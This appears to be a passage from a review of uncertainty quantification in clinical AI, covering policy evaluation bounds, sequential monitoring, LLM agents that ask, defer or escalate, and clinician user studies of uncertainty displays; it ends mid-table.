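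These bounds treat the estimated effects of common treatments as exact. In a sepsis simulator with known effects, all 152,237 conclusions were correct. When Alif and colleagues estimated the effects from simulated records instead, 10.6% were wrong. Even with 10,000 hospital stays, intervals that fully allowed for this estimation error covered at least 94% of the possible range and couldn't rank any policies.

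Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the records. They can run the policy on simulated patients, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, although the result is only as reliable as the simulator. They can also run a prospective trial, but Frost and colleagues found that only three of 50 studies that trained treatment policies on past healthcare data included one.

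### Monitoring a policy in use

A hospital that adopts a policy will check the policy's results repeatedly, which makes ordinary confidence intervals misleading. If the policy has no effect and the hospital recalculates the 95% interval after each equal batch of patients, the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes zero is about 14% after five checks and 25% after 20.

Intervals valid at every look keep the total chance of error within 5%, however often the hospital checks and whenever it decides to stop. A simple way to build them is to allow an error chance of 5% / (k × (k + 1)) at look k. This gives 2.5% at the first look, 0.83% at the second and so on, and the sum never exceeds 5%. At the tenth look the interval is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. More refined methods give narrower intervals. Bias can still make these intervals wrong, so the hospital also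 needs a fair comparison group, ideally a randomised one.

Conformal prediction also needs changes here, because patients treated under a new policy may no longer resemble the calibration cases. Adaptive versions adjust the error setting after each outcome. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. Over 1,000 predictions, though, the miss rate is only guaranteed to be within about 9 points of the target. Misses can also cluster in the hours when a patient is deteriorating.

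Conformal methods can only cover something that researchers later observe, such as the next glucose reading or the treatment a clinician chose, but nobody observes which treatment would have been best. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that most systems treat clinicians' prescriptions as the gold standard although the optimal strategy is unknown. A set that contains the clinician's choice 90% of the time describes usual practice, including its mistakes. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi) combines conformal prediction with reinforcement learning to choose ventilator settings. Readers should check what such a system's guarantee covers before relying on it.

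### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures separately for three decisions, because a good measure for one can be useless for another.

| Decision | Rank | Measure | Question it answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should treat this patient now? | 1 | Difference between acting and deferring, across sampled models | Would the clinician do better, and by how much? | The models include all important influences, and clinicians act as predicted |
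| | 2 | Cautious lower bound | Which option is better if the estimates are too optimistic? | The penalty reflects the likely error |
| | 3 | Full distribution of returns | How bad could the result be for this patient? | The data contain enough rare outcomes |
| | 4 | Disagreement between value estimates | Is the system short of data here? | Networks disagree where data are scarce |
| Should the hospital adopt the policy? | 1 | Bounds for rare treatments | Do the records support this comparison at all? | The estimated effects of common treatments are right |
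| | 2 | Confidence interval from past data | How precise is the estimated average benefit? | No important hidden factors, and enough matching patients |
| Should the hospital keep using it? | 1 | Interval valid at every look | Have results changed by more than chance? | A fair comparison group |
| | 2 | Adaptive conformal interval | Are the forecasts still as reliable as intended? | Outcomes arrive quickly |

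The first measure ranks highest because it is the only one that directly compares the AI with the clinician and allows for later deferrals. The evidence for it still comes from simulations and estimated models, so a hospital would need to test it prospectively before relying on it.

Some single-step scores are unsuitable for any of these decisions. If a network learned from clinicians' choices, a probability of 95% for a treatment means that clinicians usually give it, not that it is 95% likely to be the best. Low entropy in a policy's recommendations does not show that they are good either, since a policy that gave every patient the same drug would have an entropy of zero. Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat low entropy as a strength of their system.

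Accuracy one step ahead is also a weak guide to accuracy over a whole course of treatment. In Qin, Yu and Wang's simulator, the mean squared error was 13 times as large five steps ahead as one step ahead, and each patient simulation could run for up to 50 steps. Researchers who report forecast accuracy or coverage should measure it over the period that the treatment decision affects.

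## Measuring uncertainty in agents that ask, act and escalate

A clinical agent built on a language model might question a patient, order blood tests, read the results and propose a diagnosis. A useful test result makes the diagnosis more certain. But an early mistake can undermine later steps, and a confidence score for the final answer may not reflect that mistake. So far, the best-tested sign of a correct diagnosis is that the agent reaches it again when researchers repeat the whole consultation. Repeating consultations is expensive, and the method fails when every run makes the same mistake.

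### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to reach a diagnosis, each step is right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the agent fails in 40% of episodes (an episode is one complete run on one case).

Errors at different steps are probably not independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. An agent that records the wrong drug dose at step 2 may make several more errors because of it. The errors then cluster in a few episodes, which leaves more episodes with none. With ten steps per episode and a step accuracy of 95%, the agent would succeed in 95% of episodes if all the errors fell in the same 5%, but in only 50% if no episode contained more than one error. Any success rate between these two is also possible.

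*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the calculation that doesn't require independence. It multiplies each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The 60% figure is therefore right if researchers measured the 95% by testing each step after a correct start, but probably too low if they averaged over all steps, including those that followed an error. Lin and colleagues found that multiplying average step accuracies underestimated success for both models they tested in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In chains of questions, they found dependence between errors in only one of four set-ups, and only barely.

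Neither calculation works if the agent can correct its mistakes, for example by repeating a failed search. Multiplying the agent's stated confidences is also a problem because they may be too high.

### Tracking uncertainty across steps

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the total uncertainty of an episode as the sum of the uncertainty in the user's first request, in each of the agent's actions, and in each reply from a user or a tool. The paper points out that most existing methods track how uncertainty accumulates but ignore how new information reduces it.

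Suppose an agent estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of pulmonary embolism and a 60% chance of pneumonia, which is an entropy of 0.97 bits. A scan changes the estimates to 95% and 5%, which lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits. That is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis, and adding the two entropies (1.26 bits) or averaging them (0.63 bits) would overstate it.

An agent's uncertainty can fall even when it is failing at its task. Oh and colleagues tested two models as customer service agents on τ²-bench, where another language model plays the customer. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed episodes than of successful ones. Token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence predicted failure with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69.

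*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) sorts the methods for whole episodes into pooling, propagation and consistency. Pooling combines the confidence scores of the separate steps. If nine steps have a confidence of 99% and one has 50%, the minimum is 50% and the product is 46%, but the average is 94%, which barely reflects the weak step.

Propagation methods model how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. SAUP weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, and UProp separates the uncertainty in the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. Both need token probabilities, repeated runs or labelled episodes, which users of commercial models often lack, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). A less demanding method records the agent's stated confidence and its reasons in the agent's history, where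 later steps can use them, but this helps only if the stated confidence is informative.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) criticises these methods for treating an episode as a simple sequence. A treatment plan at step 7 may depend on a blood test from step 2 and on nothing in between.

Consistency methods repeat the whole episode and compare the results. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared these methods with token probabilities and self-assessment in five models on 478 tool-use tasks, none of them clinical. Consistency was often the best predictor of success, and self-assessment was usually the best of the methods that needed little compute, but no method was reliable in every setting. How scores were combined across steps could matter more than which score was used. For one model on the telecom tasks, the same token-probability score had an AUROC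 of 0.23 when taken from the first step and 0.73 when averaged over all steps.

### Deciding, asking or deferring

The abstention tests described earlier mostly treat "I need more information" and "a clinician should handle this" as the same response, but for an agent they are different actions with different consequences.

In the earlier deferral example, a wrong diagnosis costs 50 and a clinician's review costs 4.5, including the clinician's own errors. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being wrong about a patient and can ask a further question at a cost of 1. After the answer, half of such patients have a 2% chance of a wrong diagnosis and the other half 38%. The agent can then decide for the first half and defer for the second.

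Decide now: 0.20 × 50 = 10

Defer now: 4.5

Ask, then decide or defer: 1 + (0.5 × 0.02 × 50) + (0.5 × 4.5) = 3.75

Asking is the best choice here. If the answer left every patient at 20%, the agent would have to defer anyway, and asking would raise the loss to 5.5. The value of a question depends on whether the answer could change the next action, so a measure of current uncertainty isn't enough to choose between asking and deferring.

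Lin and colleagues make a similar point about interventions in general. An agent that has opened the wrong file and an agent that is about to email the wrong person can have the same risk of failure. Stopping the second agent is far more valuable, because nobody can take back the email once it is sent.

Many systems use a simpler rule and keep asking questions until confidence passes a threshold. The result depends heavily on how confidence is measured. In simulated consultations in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), one measure led to a diagnosis after an average of 5.20 utterances and another after 25.04. The slower measure led to more accurate diagnoses, but only 36% of them were correct. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) proposes using the estimated clinical harm of committing to a diagnosis now to choose questions and decide when to stop. It uses conformal prediction to correct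 estimates of harm that are too low.

#### Three models, 200 identical situations

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how models choose among the three actions. They presented the records of 50 synthetic patients, covering 49 conditions, at four levels of completeness (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), for 200 situations in total. In each situation, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra had to diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models weren't told how much of the record was hidden.

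At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations, and in 37 of the 50 with the full record. Some of this disagreement may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their defaults. The dataset has no labels for the best action, so we can't tell from the disagreement which model chose well.

Even with the full record, Qwen requested more information in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Qwen was not told that no more information was available, and a doctor might also want another test for some of these patients. But an agent that behaves this way in a clinic needs a rule for what happens when nobody can provide the information it requests.

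Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations where it asked and an answer existed, they compared the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same record.

| After the extra fact | Chosen by Qwen | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred | 34 | 45 |

The chosen facts led to 11 more diagnoses than the randomly picked ones, six right and five wrong. The gain in right diagnoses was 5.7 percentage points (interval −2.9 to 14.3), so the evidence of a benefit is inconclusive. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random pick was the same as the chosen fact, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

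Adding the option to ask didn't make Qwen safer overall. When it could only decide or abstain, it got 105 diagnoses right and 32 wrong. When it could also ask, it ended with 78 right and 30 wrong, so the error rate among its diagnoses rose from 23% to 28%. With the full record, however, wrong diagnoses fell by 14 percentage points.

### Escalating when the facts change

An agent working through a case also has to react when a fact is missing or a warning sign appears late. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 scenarios, such as a request to refill a prescription, and made 400 synthetic episodes from them. Each scenario has two wordings and five versions: complete, with a missing fact, with an outdated summary, with conflicting information and with a late warning sign. The agent could answer, ask, abstain or escalate to a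 human.

The table shows results for 320 test episodes, 100 of which required escalation. The prompt told the models to check for these problems and warned that a missed escalation is worse than an unnecessary one.

| Model | Acceptable action, complete information | Acceptable action, conflicting information | Escalations missed | Missed after adding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% |
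| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% |

Models often identified the danger but chose too weak a response. When a patient on thyroid medication reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss, Gemma named the likely cause but asked for clarification instead of escalating. A warning in the prompt reduced Gemma's escalations from 64% to 52% of the cases that required one.

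The models' stated confidence was little help because it averaged 83% to 95% and barely differed between right and wrong actions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that escalated on low confidence alone, the rule changed none of the models' actions.

The rules in the last column of the table combine stated confidence with word searches for conflicts, missing facts and danger signs. They improved the result for every model when a missed escalation counted five times as much as an unnecessary one, but they escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't require it. One search for a numb arm matched the phrase "pharmacy, lot number". In a separate test, the searches matched all 30 of their trigger phrases but none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". The improvement therefore probably wouldn't carry over to real messages.

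The benchmark is good evidence that a model can be accurate when given complete information and still miss escalations. It is weaker evidence of how often agents in use would miss them, because all five models are small and one author, rather than a panel of clinicians, set the correct actions.

### Passing one model's uncertainty to another

Some agents get their information from a specialist model, such as an image classifier, and have to decide how far to trust it. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, using a classifier for eight chest X-ray findings. Adding an uncertainty estimate from Monte Carlo dropout to the classifier's ordinary confidence raised the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.74 to 0.77.

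A GPT-5.1 agent then received the results for 500 patients. For each finding, it had to accept the classifier's answer or order a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. The researchers varied whether the information in the prompt included the dropout uncertainty and whether it came as raw numbers or as a label of "elevated risk" or "normal".

The agent ordered a check for 63% of the classifier's errors when it was given the raw numbers, including the uncertainty, and for 79% when it was given the label. In the half of findings where the classifier was more uncertain, the share in which the agent accepted a wrong answer fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

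Part of that fall came from ordering more checks, since the agent escalated 84% of these findings with the label and 66% without it. If the 8.5% and 2.7% are shares of all the uncertain findings, the error rate among the answers it accepted fell from about 25% to 17%, a proportionally smaller improvement.

Hauke and colleagues conclude that the agent had the information but couldn't interpret it. However, they made the label by fitting a formula to cases with known answers and choosing a cut-off, so it also contained knowledge about which numbers predict errors. The raw-number prompt gave only the typical range of the uncertainty values. A label based on the ordinary confidence alone also helped, raising the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points. Either way, developers should turn a specialist model's uncertainty into a tested recommendation before an agent uses it.

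### Repeating the whole consultation

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested agents that run on a hospital's own computers. Each agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and submits one diagnosis. The main test set, MIRA-v2, has 551 emergency cases drawn from real hospital records, with seven possible conditions. The researchers ran every case five times and scored how similar in meaning the five diagnoses were.

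This consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. The researchers then simulated a rule that accepts a diagnosis only if its score is at least 0.90.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 272 | 269 | 3 |
| Deferred to a clinician | 279 | 230 | 49 |

The agent would handle 49.4% of cases alone, with 98.9% accuracy. With only three errors in 272 cases, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.2%. The researchers also compared thresholds on the same cases, so 98.9% may be slightly too high.

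In a second experiment, they removed the medical history from the simulated patient, who then made up symptoms. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell, but it still distinguished correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Token probabilities barely changed, and for pneumonia they rose while accuracy fell.

The signal was weaker on VivaBench, a set of harder cases from published reports, where its AUROC was 0.72. At a threshold of 0.85, the agent kept 32% of cases and was right in 89.9% of them. Some of the confident errors came from imperfect reference labels, but in others the agent settled on a familiar disease and missed the decisive clue.

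Five runs take about five times as much computation as one. On MIRA-v2, three runs left seven errors among the accepted cases. Ten runs left one, but also resulted in fewer accepted cases. At a threshold of 0.85, changing the software that compares the diagnoses raised the share of cases answered from 63% to 74%, so a hospital can't copy a threshold from a paper.

### Scoring the evidence instead of the diagnosis

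Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, looked for a signal that takes less computation. When the agent is ready to submit a diagnosis, the same model rates, without seeing the diagnosis or the reasoning, whether the collected facts are sufficient for a diagnosis. It uses a five-level scale, and the score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. The table shows how many diagnoses were right among the half of cases with the highest scores.

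| Cases | Evidence score, one run | Agreement, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA-v2, seven acute conditions (551) | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Four abdominal conditions (599) | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| VivaBench, many specialties (274, or 225 for five runs) | 55.5% | 63.1% |

On MIRA-v2, the evidence score matched the performance of five runs while using about 80% less computation. It did worse on the abdominal cases because sufficient evidence doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In one patient with gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder, the first run gave the wrong diagnosis despite a high evidence score, while the other four runs were right.

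Agreement between repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that comes from the same missing fact every time. The fourth group in the study was 181 patients with one of two liver cancers. When the researchers removed all the scans from the records, accuracy in the top half fell from 98.9% to 84.6%, and several errors recurred in all five runs. Even the original 98.9% is less impressive than it looks, since every patient in that top half had the more common cancer.

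Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that each hospital test the agent on its own cases before accepting any diagnosis without review. The hospital sets a threshold that accepts half of the test cases. It then calculates a lower confidence limit for the agent's accuracy on the accepted cases and requires that limit to be at least 95%. With 150 accepted cases, the agent can make at most three errors. If one run fails the test, the hospital tries five runs, and if those also fail, a clinician reviews every case.

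Across 200 random splits of the data, a single run passed the test in 98% of splits on MIRA-v2 and 17.5% on the abdominal cases, where five runs usually passed instead. On VivaBench nothing passed, even with the requirement lowered to 90% and a stronger model as the doctor. At most 3.5% of splits passed the test and then fell below the target on the remaining cases. The splits reuse the same patients, so they can't show what would happen if the mix of patients changed.

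### What to record

A study that reports only the final diagnosis and a confidence score leaves out most of what these experiments measured. Researchers can record the following while the agent runs and add the judgements afterwards.

| When | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Information available and actions allowed | Separates a bad choice from a missing fact |
| | Action chosen, and confidence before the result arrives | Allows a calibration check at that point |
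| | Reply from the patient, clinician or tool, including failures | Shows whether the uncertainty came from outside the model |
| | Whether the step was right, and whether anyone could undo it | Shows where the first error occurred and what stopping there would be worth |
| Whole episode | Final result, judged separately from the steps | A repaired error shouldn't count as a failure |
| | How it ended: diagnosis, hand-over, unanswered question or time limit | Unfinished episodes can otherwise disappear from the results |
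| | Escalations that were required, missed, late or unnecessary | One total would hide the trade-off |
| | Right and wrong decisions after each question, with a random question for comparison | Shows whether asking improved decisions or only increased their number |
| | Number of runs, computation and clinicians' time | A better signal may cost more than it saves |

In the MIRA-v2 tests by Qiu and colleagues, the software ended 14% of consultations because they had reached the ten-round limit.

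Judging every step is expensive, and Oh and colleagues found labels for each turn in only four of 44 agent benchmarks. A study with a limited budget could label a few fixed checkpoints, such as after the history, after the first tests and just before the diagnosis. It should report calibration at each checkpoint, along with the number of episodes that reached it, because Lin and colleagues found that pooling checkpoints can hide overconfidence late in an episode. In their tests, the agent's stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone, so the step number is a useful baseline.

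Confidence intervals should treat the patient or scenario as the unit, because steps and versions of the same case resemble each other. The 320 test episodes by Zheng and colleagues come from 32 scenarios, with ten versions of each. For a rate near 50%, the interval would be about 5 percentage points either way if the episodes were independent, and about 17 if all ten versions of a scenario always had the same result.

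## Testing what clinicians do with the signal

An uncertainty signal can identify nearly all of an AI system's errors and still fail to help patients, because the result depends on how clinicians react to it. In an experiment with 259 clinicians, hiding an AI's wrong predictions led to fewer unnecessary treatments than showing them. But when those predictions were hidden, clinicians also missed needed treatments more often than they did without AI. A study that measures only overall accuracy, or only trust, can easily overlook this effect.

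### Hiding wrong predictions from 259 clinicians

Simulations of deferral usually combine the AI's answers with decisions that clinicians made without AI. This assumes that clinicians who read "the AI has abstained" will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with hospital clinicians in nine US states.

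The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

Every clinician assessed nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's scores for all three conditions and 134 to see them with some withheld. In place of a withheld score, the second group read that the model "defers to you".

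The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which AI predictions to withhold, so clinicians received a nearly perfect signal. The researchers marked 28 of the 135 predictions for withholding, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. The table shows how clinicians did on these 28, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
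| Conditions missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

These figures are from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from August 2025, showed the same pattern, with diagnostic accuracy of 66% with no AI, 56% with inaccurate predictions and 64% when the AI withheld those predictions.

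Withholding the predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its starting level. But clinicians missed 46% of diagnoses, compared with 39% with no AI, and 42% of treatments, compared with 31%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues planned the study to detect a 10-point change in diagnostic accuracy, so it could easily have failed to detect a real 7-point rise in missed diagnoses.

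The comparison between the last two columns is just as worrying. Nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong, so if a patient had the condition, the AI had almost always rated it unlikely. Clinicians who saw that rating missed 41% of needed treatments, and those who saw only the deferral message missed 42%. Withholding predictions helped only by reducing unnecessary treatments, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

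Total accuracy would have hidden the fact that clinicians did worse on the decisions for which the AI withheld its prediction. On the 107 predictions that both groups always saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76% with no AI to 81% in one group and 83% in the other. Weighted by the number of predictions, total accuracy was about 73% with no AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with some withheld, so the AI with withholding looks best overall.

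The comparison with no AI has a weakness, because all the clinicians did the cases without AI first. Missed treatments rose in both groups, which may have happened because clinicians became less thorough as the survey went on. Missed treatments didn't rise on the 107 other predictions, but there the clinicians had mostly correct advice to help them. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem.

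### Why clinicians might have missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. One is that clinicians may read a deferral as a hint that the condition is absent. The researchers tried to prevent this by making clinicians pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options before they could continue. This shows that clinicians could recognise the right definition, but not that they applied it to each case.

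The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely if it comes to mind easily. The visible scores may draw clinicians' attention to those conditions and away from the one whose score is withheld. A follow-up study could separate the two explanations by withholding all three scores for some patients. If clinicians still missed more treatments, availability bias of this kind couldn't be the reason.

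The researchers also looked at three related factors, without testing for statistical significance:

- **Difficulty.** On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the cases at 1.27 on average when predictions were withheld and 1.17 with no AI.
- **Experience.** Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians.
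- **Training.** The rise was 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so longer training didn't protect against it.

A system can also pass a case to a clinician and still show its prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction. Whether this would suit a clinic depends on how often the uncertain predictions are right. In the respiratory study, about 10% of the withheld predictions were right, so clinicians lost little by not seeing them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 70% of the 200 least certain answers are right, so hiding them would deprive clinicians of useful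 information.

### Five ways to describe an AI's performance

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical tools show physicians how the AI performed on past cases similar to the current one. The recommendation draws on an experiment with 272 people that compared five conditions. Gurney and colleagues report that showing results on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating the AI's overall accuracy did not.

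Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) first reported the experiment in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research, without selecting for physicians. The task was also non-medical, as participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
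| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, with the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer, with the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, with the AI's accuracy on similar cases and overall | 81.5% |

The original results support the claim about overall accuracy. Confidence scores did at least as well as similar cases, so the results don't show that similar cases work better. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding a difference, because the researchers chose cases in which both signals were above 80% or both were below it.

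Even the benefit of the two signals is somewhat uncertain. Behzad and colleagues compared the groups that saw them with a separately recruited group that had no AI. The fairer comparison is with the randomly assigned group that saw only the AI's answer. Against that group, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a gain of 3.5 points for confidence scores (interval 0 to 7) and 2.5 points for similar cases (interval −1 to 6).

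Gurney and colleagues also describe showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which conflicts with the original figures. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's wrong answers so that half came with a misleadingly high rating. On those, the odds that a participant followed the AI were 1.9 times as high with similar-case accuracy as with the answer alone, and 2.8 times as high with confidence scores. Both signals helped on the wrong answers with a low rating, where the odds were 45% lower with similar-case accuracy and 39% lower with confidence scores than with the answer alone.

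The finding about overall accuracy probably carries over to physicians. A figure of 80% is the same for every patient, so no one can use it to decide which answers to doubt. It can still change how much people trust the AI in general, and the wording may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students diagnosed a fictional disease with help from an AI. Some read beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. The warning about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias the students picked up.

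It is much less clear whether physicians would benefit from seeing results on similar cases. They can weigh the AI's answer against their own knowledge, and "similar" is harder to define for patients than for incomes. Participants in the income task also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a physician may find out weeks later or never. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure rather than explanation, but the experiment did not test this because every group received the same feedback. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt the idea, since physicians in its experiments struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

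### Confidence scores, intervals and natural frequencies

People tend to follow a confidence signal whether or not it is reliable. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw the advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. When the label matched the advice (high for right, low for wrong), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (interval 18 to 23). When the label was reversed, accuracy rose by 2 points (0 to 4).

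The 20-point gain is more than a real system could achieve, because the matching labels revealed whether the advice was right. Even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes wrong with high confidence. With the reversed labels, participants more often gave up a correct answer for wrong advice labeled high confidence, and they rejected much of the correct advice labeled low confidence.

Medical experts also accept wrong AI answers that are shown with an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw images of blood cells with the AI's answer and its uncertainty. They agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses to wrong answers. Some of those answers had low uncertainty scores, which would have encouraged agreement. The experts always saw the score, so the result can't show whether they would have accepted more errors without it.

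*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) asked nurses about three displays. They had mixed views of the bare prediction and disliked a simple interval, which they found unclear and of little clinical value. One nurse said the third display, a calibrated conformal interval, could help and expected colleagues to confirm the infection with a urine test before prescribing antibiotics, which would be a sensible response to uncertainty. Another would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range were narrower, but narrowing it to please users would lose the coverage that makes it trustworthy. These are opinions about a display, and the nurses might act differently with a patient.

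Probabilities are also hard to combine. Behzad and colleagues cite research on the base-rate fallacy, in which people neglect how common a condition is. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and a tool flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Only about 16% of flagged patients are ill, but people who neglect the base rate may conclude that a flagged patient probably has the disease. Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts of people. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so 18 of the 116 flagged patients are ill.

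The same format can describe an AI's reliability, as in "of 10 answers like this one, 7 were right". In an experiment on skin cancer screening, people adjusted their reliance better when calibrated uncertainty was shown as a frequency, though showing them calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself.

### Trust and confidence are poor substitutes for accuracy

Some studies report that showing uncertainty helped physicians, but the benefit is often greater trust or faster review. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* had nine physicians review an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. With an uncertainty display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Faster review is an improvement only if physicians still catch the AI's errors, and they should trust the AI more only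 where it is right.

Clinicians' confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), AI support made clinicians significantly more confident and reduced their mental effort, but did not significantly improve their diagnoses. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, and their confidence did not reflect the difference. One German trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described a possible "false sense of security" when a language model reached the same conclusion as the trainee.

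Lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad result. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing a forecast's uncertainty made users less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance. Clinicians may also barely react to the signal. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' confidence in their own diagnosis averaged 7.82 when the AI displayed high certainty and 7.69 when it displayed uncertainty.

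### A minimal user study

Researchers have little incentive to run such experiments. Hekler and Buettner point out that papers in which AI outperforms physicians attract more attention than studies of how the two work together. A basic study needs three arms:

| Arm | What clinicians see | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | Shows whether the system helps at all, and how clinicians do on cases it would hand over |
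| 2 | The AI's answer | Separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the signal |
| 3 | The AI's answer with the signal, as the real tool would display it | Tests the signal |

If the tool will withhold answers, a fourth arm should show those answers with a warning. Researchers should randomly assign clinicians to the arms and first give everyone a few cases without AI to measure their starting skill. The first arm then continues without AI. Tiredness and practice affect all arms equally, which avoids the weakness in the respiratory study.

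Researchers should use the signal from the real system, including its real mistakes, and lock its settings beforehand. They can include extra cases in which the AI is wrong, as long as they weight the results to match the expected mix of cases. But clinicians who see errors in half of their cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

**Outcomes.** The main outcome should be the treatment or test that clinicians choose, with confidence and trust as secondary outcomes. Researchers should report it separately for four kinds of case:

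| | AI confident | AI uncertain or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | How often do clinicians reject good advice? | Do they do at least as well as with no AI? |
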